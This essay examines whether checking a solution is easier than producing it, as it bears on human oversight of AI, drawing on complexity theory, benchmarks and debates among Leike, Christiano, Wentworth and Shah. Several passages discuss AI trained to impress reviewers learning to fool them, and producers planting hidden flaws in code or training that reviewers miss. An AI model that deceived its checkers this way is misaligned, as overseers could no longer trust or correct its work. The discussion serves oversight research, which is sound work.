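# Whether checking a solution is easier than producing it, for human checkers

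## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

Producing means finding or writing a solution, which may be a proof, a program, a diagnosis or a translation. Checking means judging whether someone else's solution is correct. Many people believe that checking is easier, and everyday experience supports this up to a point. For example, a crossword can take an evening to fill in and a few minutes to confirm. Education researchers, computer scientists and AI researchers have all studied how far the belief holds, mostly without reading one another's work.

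The question is now practical because people have to judge AI work that they did not do and in some cases could not do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). By August 2026 Anthropic counted 26% of its research and development work as led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person can approve the result without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

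Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Most of these methods give the human judge help from other AI systems, such as a model that points out possible flaws in a solution (critique) or a pair of models that argue before the judge (debate). The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, states the assumption behind these methods, which is that they are viable only if checking a solution is easier than producing it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues worry that oversight gets harder as solutions get harder to check.

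### Answers and arguments

To check whether x = 2 solves the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a person can substitute 2 for x. This gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, so 2 is a root. This is answer checking, which means testing a final result directly. It takes one line of arithmetic, and a person who has never learned to solve a quadratic can do it.

The substitution does not show that the list of roots is complete. The list is missing x = 3, since 9 − 15 + 6 is also 0. Even with 3 added, further substitution cannot rule out a third root, because there are always more numbers to try. Ruling one out takes an argument. The left-hand side equals (x − 2)(x − 3), and a product of two numbers is zero only when at least one of them is zero, so x must be 2 or 3.

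Argument checking means judging whether a chain of steps establishes its conclusion. Here the checker has to multiply out the brackets and know the rule about products that justifies the last step (its warrant). Suppose the person who offered x = 2 had factored correctly and then divided both sides by x − 3, leaving x − 2 = 0. Dividing by x − 3 is legitimate only if x is not 3, so the step discards the second root without any visible sign. A checker who only substitutes 2 into the equation will miss this error, because 2 is still a solution.

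The same gap appears in much harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI checkers on 200 solutions that AI models wrote to recent Olympiad-level problems. It builds on the established finding that a language model can reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps, so a matching answer is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. More than three quarters of its cases are open-ended, and a proof usually has no final answer to match.

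Many stock examples of easy checking are answer checks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* begins with sudoku, where finding the solution takes many trials but confirming a finished grid is trivial, because the checker can apply the puzzle's rules to the grid without knowing how the solver filled it in. This check does not show whether the puzzle has only one solution.

### Less time, more success, less competence

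"Easier" is also ambiguous. It can mean that checking takes less time than producing, that people succeed at it more often, or that it requires less competence. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives evidence of all three kinds in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an influential defence of the belief that checking is easier. On time, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. On success, he says that separate review committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time, which he takes as a sign that reviewing works. On competence, he observes that most of the audience at a sports match can tell who is ahead, although few of them could play. The agreement figure is the weakest of the three as evidence, since two committees can agree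 and both be wrong.

Checking can be easier than producing in that it takes less time, requires less knowledge or is more reliable, and one of these can hold without the others. Suppose a law firm receives an English translation of a Finnish contract. A lawyer fluent in both languages would need two hours to translate the contract but only ten minutes to check the translation. Her colleague reads no Finnish, so he couldn't compare the two texts even if he had ten days. The check therefore saves time but requires the same knowledge of Finnish as the translation did. Suppose also that the fluent lawyer translates 95 in 100 clauses correctly herself, but catches only six of every ten faulty clauses when she reads someone else's smooth translation. Checking is then faster than translating but possibly a worse way to end up with a sound contract. Her colleague can still confirm that every date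 and sum of money in the Finnish text reappears in the English one, which requires hardly any competence but covers only a small part of what could be wrong.

For the oversight of AI, competence is the sense that matters most, though time matters too. Bodkin and colleagues quote the two standard definitions of scalable oversight, which differ on which sense they emphasize. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More reviewers or more hours would relieve the shortage of oversight in the 2016 definition but would do little about the shortage of skill in the 2022 one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also says that supervision can fail in either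 way, because an AI system may work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty exceeds what experts can understand.

However, competence cannot be completely separated from time. Anyone who can check candidates can also, in principle, produce a solution by proposing candidates and testing them one after another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes from this that checking and producing differ in how much work the search takes. A person who can only substitute numbers will find both roots of the quadratic above by trying 1, 2 and 3, but would never finish if there were billions of candidates. Saying that checking requires less competence therefore means that someone can check a solution in a reasonable time but could not have found it in a reasonable time.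 Such a person may mainly lack a sense of where to look.

Success rates for producing and checking also need to be compared carefully, because a guesser will almost never write a correct proof but will give the right yes-or-no verdict about half the time. A checker's success rate also depends on the mix of correct and faulty work. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models whose work Pandit and colleagues collected, wrote 72 of the solutions, and only 4 were correct throughout. A checker who rejected all 72 without reading them would have been right 94% of the time. The study therefore reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rate at which a checker accepts correct work and the rate at which they reject faulty work.

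When Pandit and colleagues had three AI models check their own solutions step by step, each model's rate of correct verdicts was higher than its rate of correct steps. They read this as a sign that checking tends to be easier. But a model that approved all its own steps would score exactly as well at checking as at solving, so it would do better at checking if it rejected even slightly more wrong steps than correct ones. Across all the AI checkers, the weaker ones approved nearly every step, and the ranking of checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some baseline of solving ability may be a prerequisite for checking. The models therefore succeeded more often at checking than at solving, but checking well may still require some ability to solve. Studies of people are needed to show whether the same is true of them.

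### Who is checking, and what the check must establish

Whether checking is easier than producing can depend on whether the checker is a lay person, a student or an expert. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), lay people can reliably label simple images or say whether a text is positive or negative in tone, but cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate or whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. Students, who have part of the relevant knowledge, are useful for comparing the two abilities in the same person because researchers can ask them both to write a solution and to check one.

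Using experts doesn't guarantee that checking will be easy either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that exceed any single expert's competence. Experts can also be slow within their competence. Most of the human graders for *Hard2Verify* had advanced graduate training in mathematics, and they had the official solutions, but grading still took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution including several rounds of review. One of the models took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. Checking was much slower than that, though it may or may not have been quick compared with a human contestant's effort. The comparison therefore depends on whether the producer is the checker, another person or an AI system.

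A checker's beliefs about the producer can also affect the check. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who think an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. That would push them toward false acceptance, which means judging a faulty solution to be correct.

"Checking" also covers several tasks of unequal difficulty. In the flawed solution of the quadratic, a checker who happens to try x = 3 will notice that a root is missing but may not know where the argument broke down. Locating the fault means finding the division by x − 3. Confirming that a sound solution has no faults means checking every step and how the steps fit together. AI checkers show a difference between the first two tasks. GPT-5, the best of the 29 checkers in *Hard2Verify*, reached a balanced accuracy of about 90% in judging whether whole solutions were correct and about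 71% in naming the first faulty step. Part of the drop comes from the form of the question, since a solution has about nine steps to choose from and a verdict has only two options. When *Hard2Verify* instead derived the first faulty step from the model's verdicts on each step, the figure rose to about 77%.

Confirming a fault that someone else has pointed out is easier still. Leike relies on this in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he hopes that a bug that is very hard to find will be much easier to recognise once a model has pointed it out. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, accepts this about single faults but objects that it does not help people judge what they ultimately want to know, which is whether a program does exactly what it should and has no faults left. Mathematicians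 seem to find that kind of judgement difficult too. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, describe colleagues who will not accept a proof until they have gone through all of it in one unbroken train of thought. Selden and Selden conjecture that some errors sit in a small part of a proof while others are global, so a reader cannot just check the first half and then forget it.

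### Two vocabularies and three positions

AI researchers usually call producing "generation" and checking "verification", and they call the difference between them the "generation-verification gap". *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to two older distinctions, between recalling and recognising something in psychology and between finding and checking solutions in computer science. Researchers on mathematical proof call producing a proof "construction" and checking one "validation".

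Leike uses "evaluation" to mean checking. But Spratte (2024) explains in *Models for proof comprehension in secondary and tertiary education* that in research on proof, the word means judging a proof by anything except its correctness, such as its beauty or its power to explain. Proof researchers also treat proof comprehension as separate, meaning that a student reads a proof assumed to be correct in order to understand it. A good score on a comprehension test is therefore not direct evidence that the student would have caught an error.

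Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, report from experience that two mathematicians who disagree about a proof often go through it together and typically end up agreeing on an expanded version or on a mistake. Spratte cites later studies in which professional mathematicians reached substantially different verdicts on the same text, especially about how much detail a proof must contain. These findings are compatible, since people who disagree when working alone may still come to agree when they talk. But anyone studying checking has to specify whose verdict counts as correct.

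There are three positions on whether checking is easier than producing. Leike and Wei hold that it is for a wide range of tasks, which would allow people to supervise work they could not have done themselves. Wentworth holds that this is safe to assume only for problems whose solutions are easy to check in the first place, roughly the class computer scientists call NP, and that people have wrongly generalized from such problems. Annie and John Selden, who study how students learn to prove theorems, hold that checking a proof and constructing one each involve the other, so a person who checks a multi-step argument needs much of the competence required to write one.

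## The case that checking is easier

Defenders of the view that checking is easier start from a theory in computer science and use everyday examples to extend it to scientific research. The main defenders are Wei, Leike and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and makes a narrower argument about research that people delegate to AI. Most of their arguments show that checking takes less time or less searching, and only a few show that someone can check a solution while knowing less than the person who produced it.

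### P and NP

Computer scientists rate the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always answers within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra information that lets an algorithm check the answer within such a bound. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

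Deciding whether a sudoku has a solution is a problem of this kind, and a completed grid is the certificate. If the setter fills in 30 of an ordinary sudoku's 81 cells, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the 51 blanks, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer that tried a billion fillings a second would need more than 10³² years to try them all. To check one filling, the computer tests whether the nine digits are all different in each row, column and 3 × 3 box, which takes 27 tests, and confirms that the 30 original digits are unchanged. On a 16 × 16 grid with half the cells blank, the number of tests rises from 27 to 48, while the number of fillings rises to about 10¹⁵⁴.

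Nobody solves a sudoku by trying every filling. A person who sees that a row lacks only a 7 writes it in, which rules out an enormous number of fillings. The size of the search space therefore doesn't show that the puzzle is hard unless shortcuts like this one sometimes run out. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that an algorithm that solved it within a fixed power of the grid's size would give a similarly fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no such algorithm exists, and every method of solving sudokus will take a very long time on some large grids.

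If P ≠ NP, then some problems have certificates that are quick to check, but no method that quickly answers every case. Leike notes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. He adds that the gap also appears in practice for problems such as proof search, with all the algorithms people have thought of.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that any particular puzzle is hard, because P ≠ NP is a claim about worst cases. It also would not show that the tasks people care about belong to NP. For example, there is no short list of tests for whether a legal brief is sound or a drug is safe. The theory also measures difficulty in steps, on the assumption that the checker has the right tests and carries them out without mistakes, so it does not measure how much a human checker has to know.

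Membership in NP also guarantees a quick check only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there is no such grid to check when someone claims it has none. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, describes the difficulty as knowing whether you have looked hard enough. Some problems have certificates showing that no solution exists, but these are harder to obtain.

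Cook's post also contains two of the better examples of checks that require less knowledge. One is factoring. A person who tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but only one multiplication to check it. Finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, yet checking them still takes a split second. The checker only needs to know how to multiply, whereas the best factoring methods use advanced number theory.

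The other example is a differential equation, which relates a function to its own rate of change. Introductory courses teach solution techniques that students at that level can't justify, but a student can check the resulting function by putting it back into the equation. The student still has to know how to differentiate. Both are answer checks, and neither requires following the reasoning that led to the answer.

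### Wei's asymmetry of verification

In a 2025 essay, Wei extends the idea to tasks that have no formal definition, using the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark for AI systems that search the web, can require reading hundreds of sites, but checking a proposed answer against the question's conditions takes far less time. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works.

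The Instagram example bears most directly on competence, since the layperson could not have written any of the code. A layperson can confirm that photos load and messages arrive, but could use the site for years without finding out whether it stores passwords safely, which is also part of working properly.

Wei thinks the asymmetry has exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. He also thinks some solutions are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, though it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

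These reversed cases compare checking a proposal with merely making one. If producing a solution means arriving at a correct one, the gap narrows or disappears. A writer who wanted every statement in the essay to be true would have to check them too, and nobody could responsibly recommend the diet without the years of trials. The cases still matter for oversight because an AI system can very easily produce proposals that people then have to check.

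People can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem. Good test cases let a programmer check a solution without the tedium of reading the code. Sometimes the preparation helps only a little. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles many answers but leaves others to look up. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and that person usually needs to understand the problem well. The later checker needs less competence because they can rely on that person's understanding. Nobody can prepare a check in this way for a problem that no trustworthy person has solved, unless the problem has a test of its own, as factoring does.

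Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

From these he derives what he calls verifier's law, under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The reason is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and receives a score for each. A fast, reliable check can provide that score.

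Wei's main illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a sophisticated form of guess and check. A typical problem for it is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly test whether any of the 11 overlap or stick out, then compare valid arrangements by the side length of the outer hexagon. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years. However, finding the better of two arrangements doesn't show that no smaller hexagon exists.

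Wei supports verifier's law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. This evidence is limited because, as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. More importantly, the law is about training AI, and the checker is usually a program. None of its five conditions concerns what a human checker has to know. A person could watch AlphaEvolve improve its score for weeks without understanding any of the arrangements. The essay is therefore good evidence that many tasks have fast checks, but much weaker evidence about whether people can judge work that has none.

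### Games, purchases and peer review

Leike looks at tasks that people already judge for one another. He argues that a contest is worth watching only if spectators can follow it and the best players stand out. Football spectators can look at the scoreboard, and chess spectators can count the pieces, although Leike concedes that evaluating a position well can be difficult. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If those assessments were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that stopped doing assessments would outcompete the rest.

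Sports and phones support the claim that checking requires less competence, but both are favourable examples. A sport that spectators couldn't follow would never have found an audience, so we can learn little from the sports that survive about tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to judge. Phone buyers judge partly by their own preferences, and no engineer can overrule them about whether a phone is pleasant to hold. A proof, by contrast, can be wrong even if every reader likes it.

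Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements. A buyer would need laboratory equipment to check whether a pill contains what the label promises, and poor products often flood the market. The argument about employers is mainly about time. It shows that a quick assessment provides some information, but the assessor could be a manager who used to do the same job.

Peer review comes closest to the work AI researchers would like to delegate. Leike admits that judging research is notoriously difficult and that funders rely on crude measures such as citation counts. But he is impressed by how often the NeurIPS committees agreed. They agreed on 77% of decisions overall, and on accepting 94% of the papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. He compares this with the 70–80% agreement among the people OpenAI paid to label its models' outputs.

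Some agreement would occur by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). The 77% figure is clearly higher, but by less than it first appears. The reviewers are researchers in the same field, and many of them submit papers to the same conference. So peer review shows that people roughly as competent as the authors can reach a somewhat informative verdict in much less time, but not that people without that competence could.

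### The claim about research, and its first audience

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) said that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He included alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wants AI to do most alignment research while people concentrate on judging the results, because some of the problems may have no solution simple enough for people to think of in the time available.

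The audience began by raising exceptions. Leike volunteered that writing your signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is yours, and that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. A listener pointed out that digital signatures work the opposite way, since forging one without the secret key is very hard but anyone can verify a genuine one. Both are right about their own examples. Cryptographers can make checking easy or hard by deciding who gets which key, so cryptography doesn't show that checking is easier or harder in general.

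When the discussion turned to producers who try to mislead the checker, Leike called this exactly the right question. He had granted in the earlier essay that adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His example was that someone who controls only the randomness used in training an AI model can plant a hidden flaw in it. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it in the training code, and more time would not obviously help. Leike also wondered whether reading code is easier than writing it when the reviewer is not allowed to run it, for example because running it would be dangerous. He thought it could be easier to find a hidden flaw by rewriting the code from scratch.

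Another listener brought up a theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. By asking random questions, the checker can become convinced of facts far beyond its own ability to work out, such as that White has a winning position in a generalized form of chess. Leike seems to need this kind of checking, but the listener added that the proof depends on translating the problem into polynomial algebra, and that he had tried and failed to think of anything comparable for ordinary tasks.

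Leike also drew on human institutions. People who run companies somehow manage to evaluate colleagues whose specialties they don't share. He was less confident about harder cases, doubting that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. He guessed that poor evaluation at the higher levels is partly why institutions drift from their purpose.

His main argument about alignment research in particular is that it would be very strange if judging an idea were as hard as having it. A person who found a good idea could then not convince anybody else, and every developer would have to discover it independently. Human research depends on people recognizing one another's good ideas, so he thinks evaluation is probably easier in alignment too.

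The argument has a gap, because ideas can convince people without being right. A commenter raised this in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 discussion of an earlier post by Leike. The commenter worried that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Ideas could then spread in a field even if its members judge them badly. Another commenter noted that readers of human research also rely on the good faith of researchers, whose mistakes are mostly honest. Some apparently successful evaluation may therefore be justified trust in the producer, and that trust might not carry over to an AI system.

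### Judging delegated research well enough

In the same discussion, Christiano defended delegation against Wentworth's objection that AI trained to impress human reviewers would learn to fool them. He mainly argued that the value of delegating alignment research depends on how well people can evaluate claims and arguments about alignment. He thought it was obviously wrong that evaluation gives no advantage until people are nearly perfect at it. He also distinguished the claim that "recognition is not trivial" from the claim that recognition is as hard as generation.

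A made-up example shows why the degree matters. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 100 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones will accept 80 sound and 90 unsound proposals, so fewer than half of the accepted proposals are sound. A second reviewer who also accepts 80% of the sound proposals but only 1% of the unsound ones will accept 80 sound and 9 unsound, so about 90% are sound. The second reviewer still misses a fifth of the sound proposals but is far more useful. The result also depends on the quality of the AI system's proposals. If only one in 1,000 were sound, about 7% of the proposals the second reviewer accepted would be sound on average.

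Christiano also expected the answer to vary by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he thought recognizing a good idea was far easier than having one, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. In other fields, he thought everything rests on complicated judgements and searching for clever arguments achieves little. He placed alignment research somewhere in between, but said this was not at all clear.

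He agreed that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. But he thought that in a long one, where equally well-informed critics look for holes, doing good work soon becomes easier. He based this judgement on experience with human researchers and offered no measurements. It also assumes that the checkers get a good deal of help from critics who know as much as the producer.

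Leike's position was more cautious than the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation". He distinguished a strong version of the claim from a weaker one. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one, and he thought it unlikely to be true. He worried about accepting bad proposals rather than rejecting good ones, because a system that can generate many more proposals makes up for the good ones rejected by mistake. The weaker version is only that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

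Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who posts as rohinmshah, compares delegating research to AI with hiring. He wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is, because he expects them to do better work. He accepts the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it, though he thinks such risks are more severe with AI. The comparison shows the benefit of delegation, but employers can limit that risk without judging the work itself, for example by checking references and a candidate's record.

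By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, based part of his case on the checkers' competence. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does, because alignment research is their own field of expertise. This argument is reasonable for experts who oversee a system about as capable as they are, but it depends on their expertise. He reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which he says include alignment research. He hopes to focus on the parts of the research where progress can be measured, and to write and refine scoring guides for some of the other parts.

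One commenter in the 2022 discussion gave a related reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves even if AI could do much of it. Progress might be hard to recognize, and people who are very good at the research are more likely to know what to look for.

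## The case that checking is easier only for some problems

Wentworth accepts that checking is easier than producing for problems in NP, such as sudoku. But people who build their intuition on NP see only problems that are quick to check, so he thinks the theory supports only the conclusion that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy. That conclusion is not a tautology, because a problem could be quick to check and just as quick to solve.

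Wentworth suspects that everyday experience, like popular sports, is a biased sample, because people mostly pay others for work whose results they can judge, which is the easiest work to outsource. The more work people do themselves because they couldn't judge someone else's results, the more this bias weakens Leike's evidence from employers and phone buyers. Wentworth doesn't estimate how much of this work there is.

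### The halting example

Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone who has had one programming lesson can produce such a program, for example one that prints a word and stops. But checking whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

The standard proof starts by assuming that a program H can read any program, together with its input, and correctly report whether it would halt. H could then be used to build a second program, D, that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H reports that p would halt, and halts if H reports that p would run forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports, so H is wrong about D.

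Several commenters objected that Wentworth's two tasks don't match, because the producer writes one program of their choosing while the checker needs a method that works for all programs. A checker given only the one-line program can see at once that it halts, and any program without loops or recursive calls is nearly as easy to check. One commenter suggested a cleaner example. A person can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone checking a 2,000-digit number for this property would apparently have to factor it, unless the producer also supplies the two primes, which are quick to check.

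Whether checking is easier depends on what the checker receives. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the popular belief that finding true statements about how a program behaves is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies. Their checker receives a specific claim to test, whereas Wentworth's receives only a program.

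Another commenter pointed out that checking can never be harder than solving if the checker can choose how to check, because the checker can always ignore what the producer wrote and run the producer's method again. This is correct in complexity theory, but it is little help to a person who is checking the work because they could not have done it themselves.

### Asking for another version

Christiano replied to Wentworth that people who delegate work don't need to be able to judge every case. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to check, since they would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall". But they can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if they ask for a program that halts and receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, they can send it back.

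This works as long as someone can supply a version the buyer can check. If there were only just enough sand for six inches, every pile anyone could build would be very close to the limit, and the buyer would have to pay for the instruments, trust the builder or go without.

Some of Wentworth's other examples are like this. In one, a hundred workers build an expensive product that fails if any of them makes a mistake. One worker makes a backup connector, and the product fails at launch. Finding out whether the connector caused the failure would be a large project, and a second connector would be no easier to judge. Another example is a biology paper that reports how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsy fabrication or misused statistics, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right. The reader could ask for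 a replication, which might cost as much as the original study.

Rejecting work that people can't check is safe, but it gives up the benefit of delegating. If AI systems produce only alignment research that people can't check, and people reject all of it, people will have to do the research themselves.

The buyer must also know which solutions they can't check. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth distinguishes work that leaves a reviewer unsure from work the reviewer confidently misjudges. Only the first kind gets sent back. The commenter expects the second kind to be rare with a good reviewer, but repeated requests make it more likely to get through. If a producer can make only faulty solutions, and a reviewer mistakes one in 50 of them for sound, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 submissions, assuming the mistakes are independent.

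The risk is greater if the producer is looking for solutions that will fool the reviewer. Wentworth expects checking to be hard under this kind of pressure, and also when something must hold in every case, such as software having no security holes. Christiano agreed that it is much harder to confirm that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But like Leike, he thought that once someone points out a real flaw, others can easily confirm it. He asked Wentworth for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

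Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to recognize such vulnerabilities if they existed, so not having seen any is only weak evidence that there are none. Christiano replied that people can look for intermediate cases that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can also prove that a vulnerability is real by using it to attack the system. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

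Christiano's argument is the stronger one for software, because his test doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of the explanation. The test is harder to extend to arguments, because a person who claims to have found a flaw in a plan for aligning AI often has no attack to run and can only offer another argument.

### Why producing can be easier

A producer can choose a method they understand, but a checker has to deal with whatever method the producer chose. In Wentworth's example, a contractor delivers a large piece of C code for part of an app, and the client wants to know whether it does what they asked for and whether it has security holes. There are tools for proving such things, but stating the requirements precisely enough for them is often as much work as writing the code.

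Suppose the code has to copy a customer's name into a space that holds 64 characters. In C, a longer name can overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which attackers can exploit. A programmer who writes the code herself can cut the name to a safe length just before the copy and know that this step is safe. The contractor's version may be just as safe because another file, thousands of lines away, already limits the length of names. To confirm this, she has to trace every route by which a name could reach the copy. This may take more skill than writing her own version.

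It is easy to write harmless HTML, the code that web pages are made of, but hard to confirm that a stranger's HTML is harmless. Most sites therefore limit users to a simpler formatting language or a visual editor, which leaves much less to check.

Producers also know something about how they reached a solution. In the 2022 discussion of delegated research, Wentworth asked readers to imagine all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good proposals for aligning AI. Only some of these would really be good, and he expected them to form an exponentially smaller set. Another commenter illustrated the idea with made-up figures. If 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a random choice among the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

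Christiano replied that this count applies equally to proposals written by people. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can observe the thinking behind them and trust that process as well as the result. But nobody picks a proposal at random from all the persuasive ones. An author trying to find the truth will search a very different part of the set from one trying to persuade, so the count mainly shows how much a proposal's quality depends on its author's aims. A checker who sees only the finished document has little evidence about those aims.

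### Household goods and delegation

Wentworth later attributed most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would make delegation generally workable. Wentworth himself thinks people are bad at judging even the things they buy. He expects that if he deeply researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

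One of Wentworth's examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. The buyer feels cold air coming from the machine and may never notice the warm air. Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to have similar defects, because people don't fully understand what they want from it or what to pay attention to.

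Several readers questioned the examples. One pointed out that he can tell that a chair is comfortable, a water bottle doesn't leak and a pepper grinder grinds pepper, although he couldn't make any of them. Wentworth replied that he has often had a sore neck from looking at a badly placed screen, and that it took some effort to work out why, because the discomfort comes hours after he sits down and he adjusts his posture without noticing. He argued that buyers can easily get the properties they can check, but that those rarely include every property that matters to them.

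Both are right about chairs, and the examples don't show which kind of property is more common. Wentworth says his claim can be tested, but that doing so would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many products in depth. Another commenter had the opposite experience. When he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed.

### "Easy" and "easier"

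Shah objected that Wentworth had answered the wrong claim. Shah and Christiano hold that checking is *easier than producing*, while the household examples are about whether checking is *easy*. Shah doesn't much care whether his refrigerator has a hidden defect unless designing a better one would be easier than noticing the defect. Another commenter doubted that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, since Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good.

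Checking a solution can be easier than producing it and still be hard. Suppose it takes 20 hours of research to find out that a refrigerator will break down early, and 20,000 hours to design a better one. Checking takes a thousandth of the work, but a buyer who spends one hour on the purchase will still miss the defect. Checking can also be easy without being easier than producing the answer. For example, checking that 7 + 5 = 12 is no easier than working out the sum. The halting example and the contractor's code challenge the claim that checking is easier than producing, while the air conditioner and the sore neck challenge only the claim that checking is easy.

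Much of the dispute about delegation comes from confusing whether checking is easier than producing with whether people can check well enough. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. His reply defends the claim that reviewing is easier than writing, since a stricter standard makes both jobs harder, but it doesn't show that anyone could meet that standard.

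The comparative claim is the relevant one for deciding whether to delegate a task or do it oneself. Shah uses it this way in an example where people have AI systems twice as smart as they are and must align systems four times as smart. He thinks further research by people alone is unlikely to change much if the first systems are not aligned, and that people will do better with the systems' help if they are. In either case, he argues, delegation doesn't depend on checking being easy. But the people in his example still need to find out which case they are in before they rely on the research, and this depends on how well they can check.

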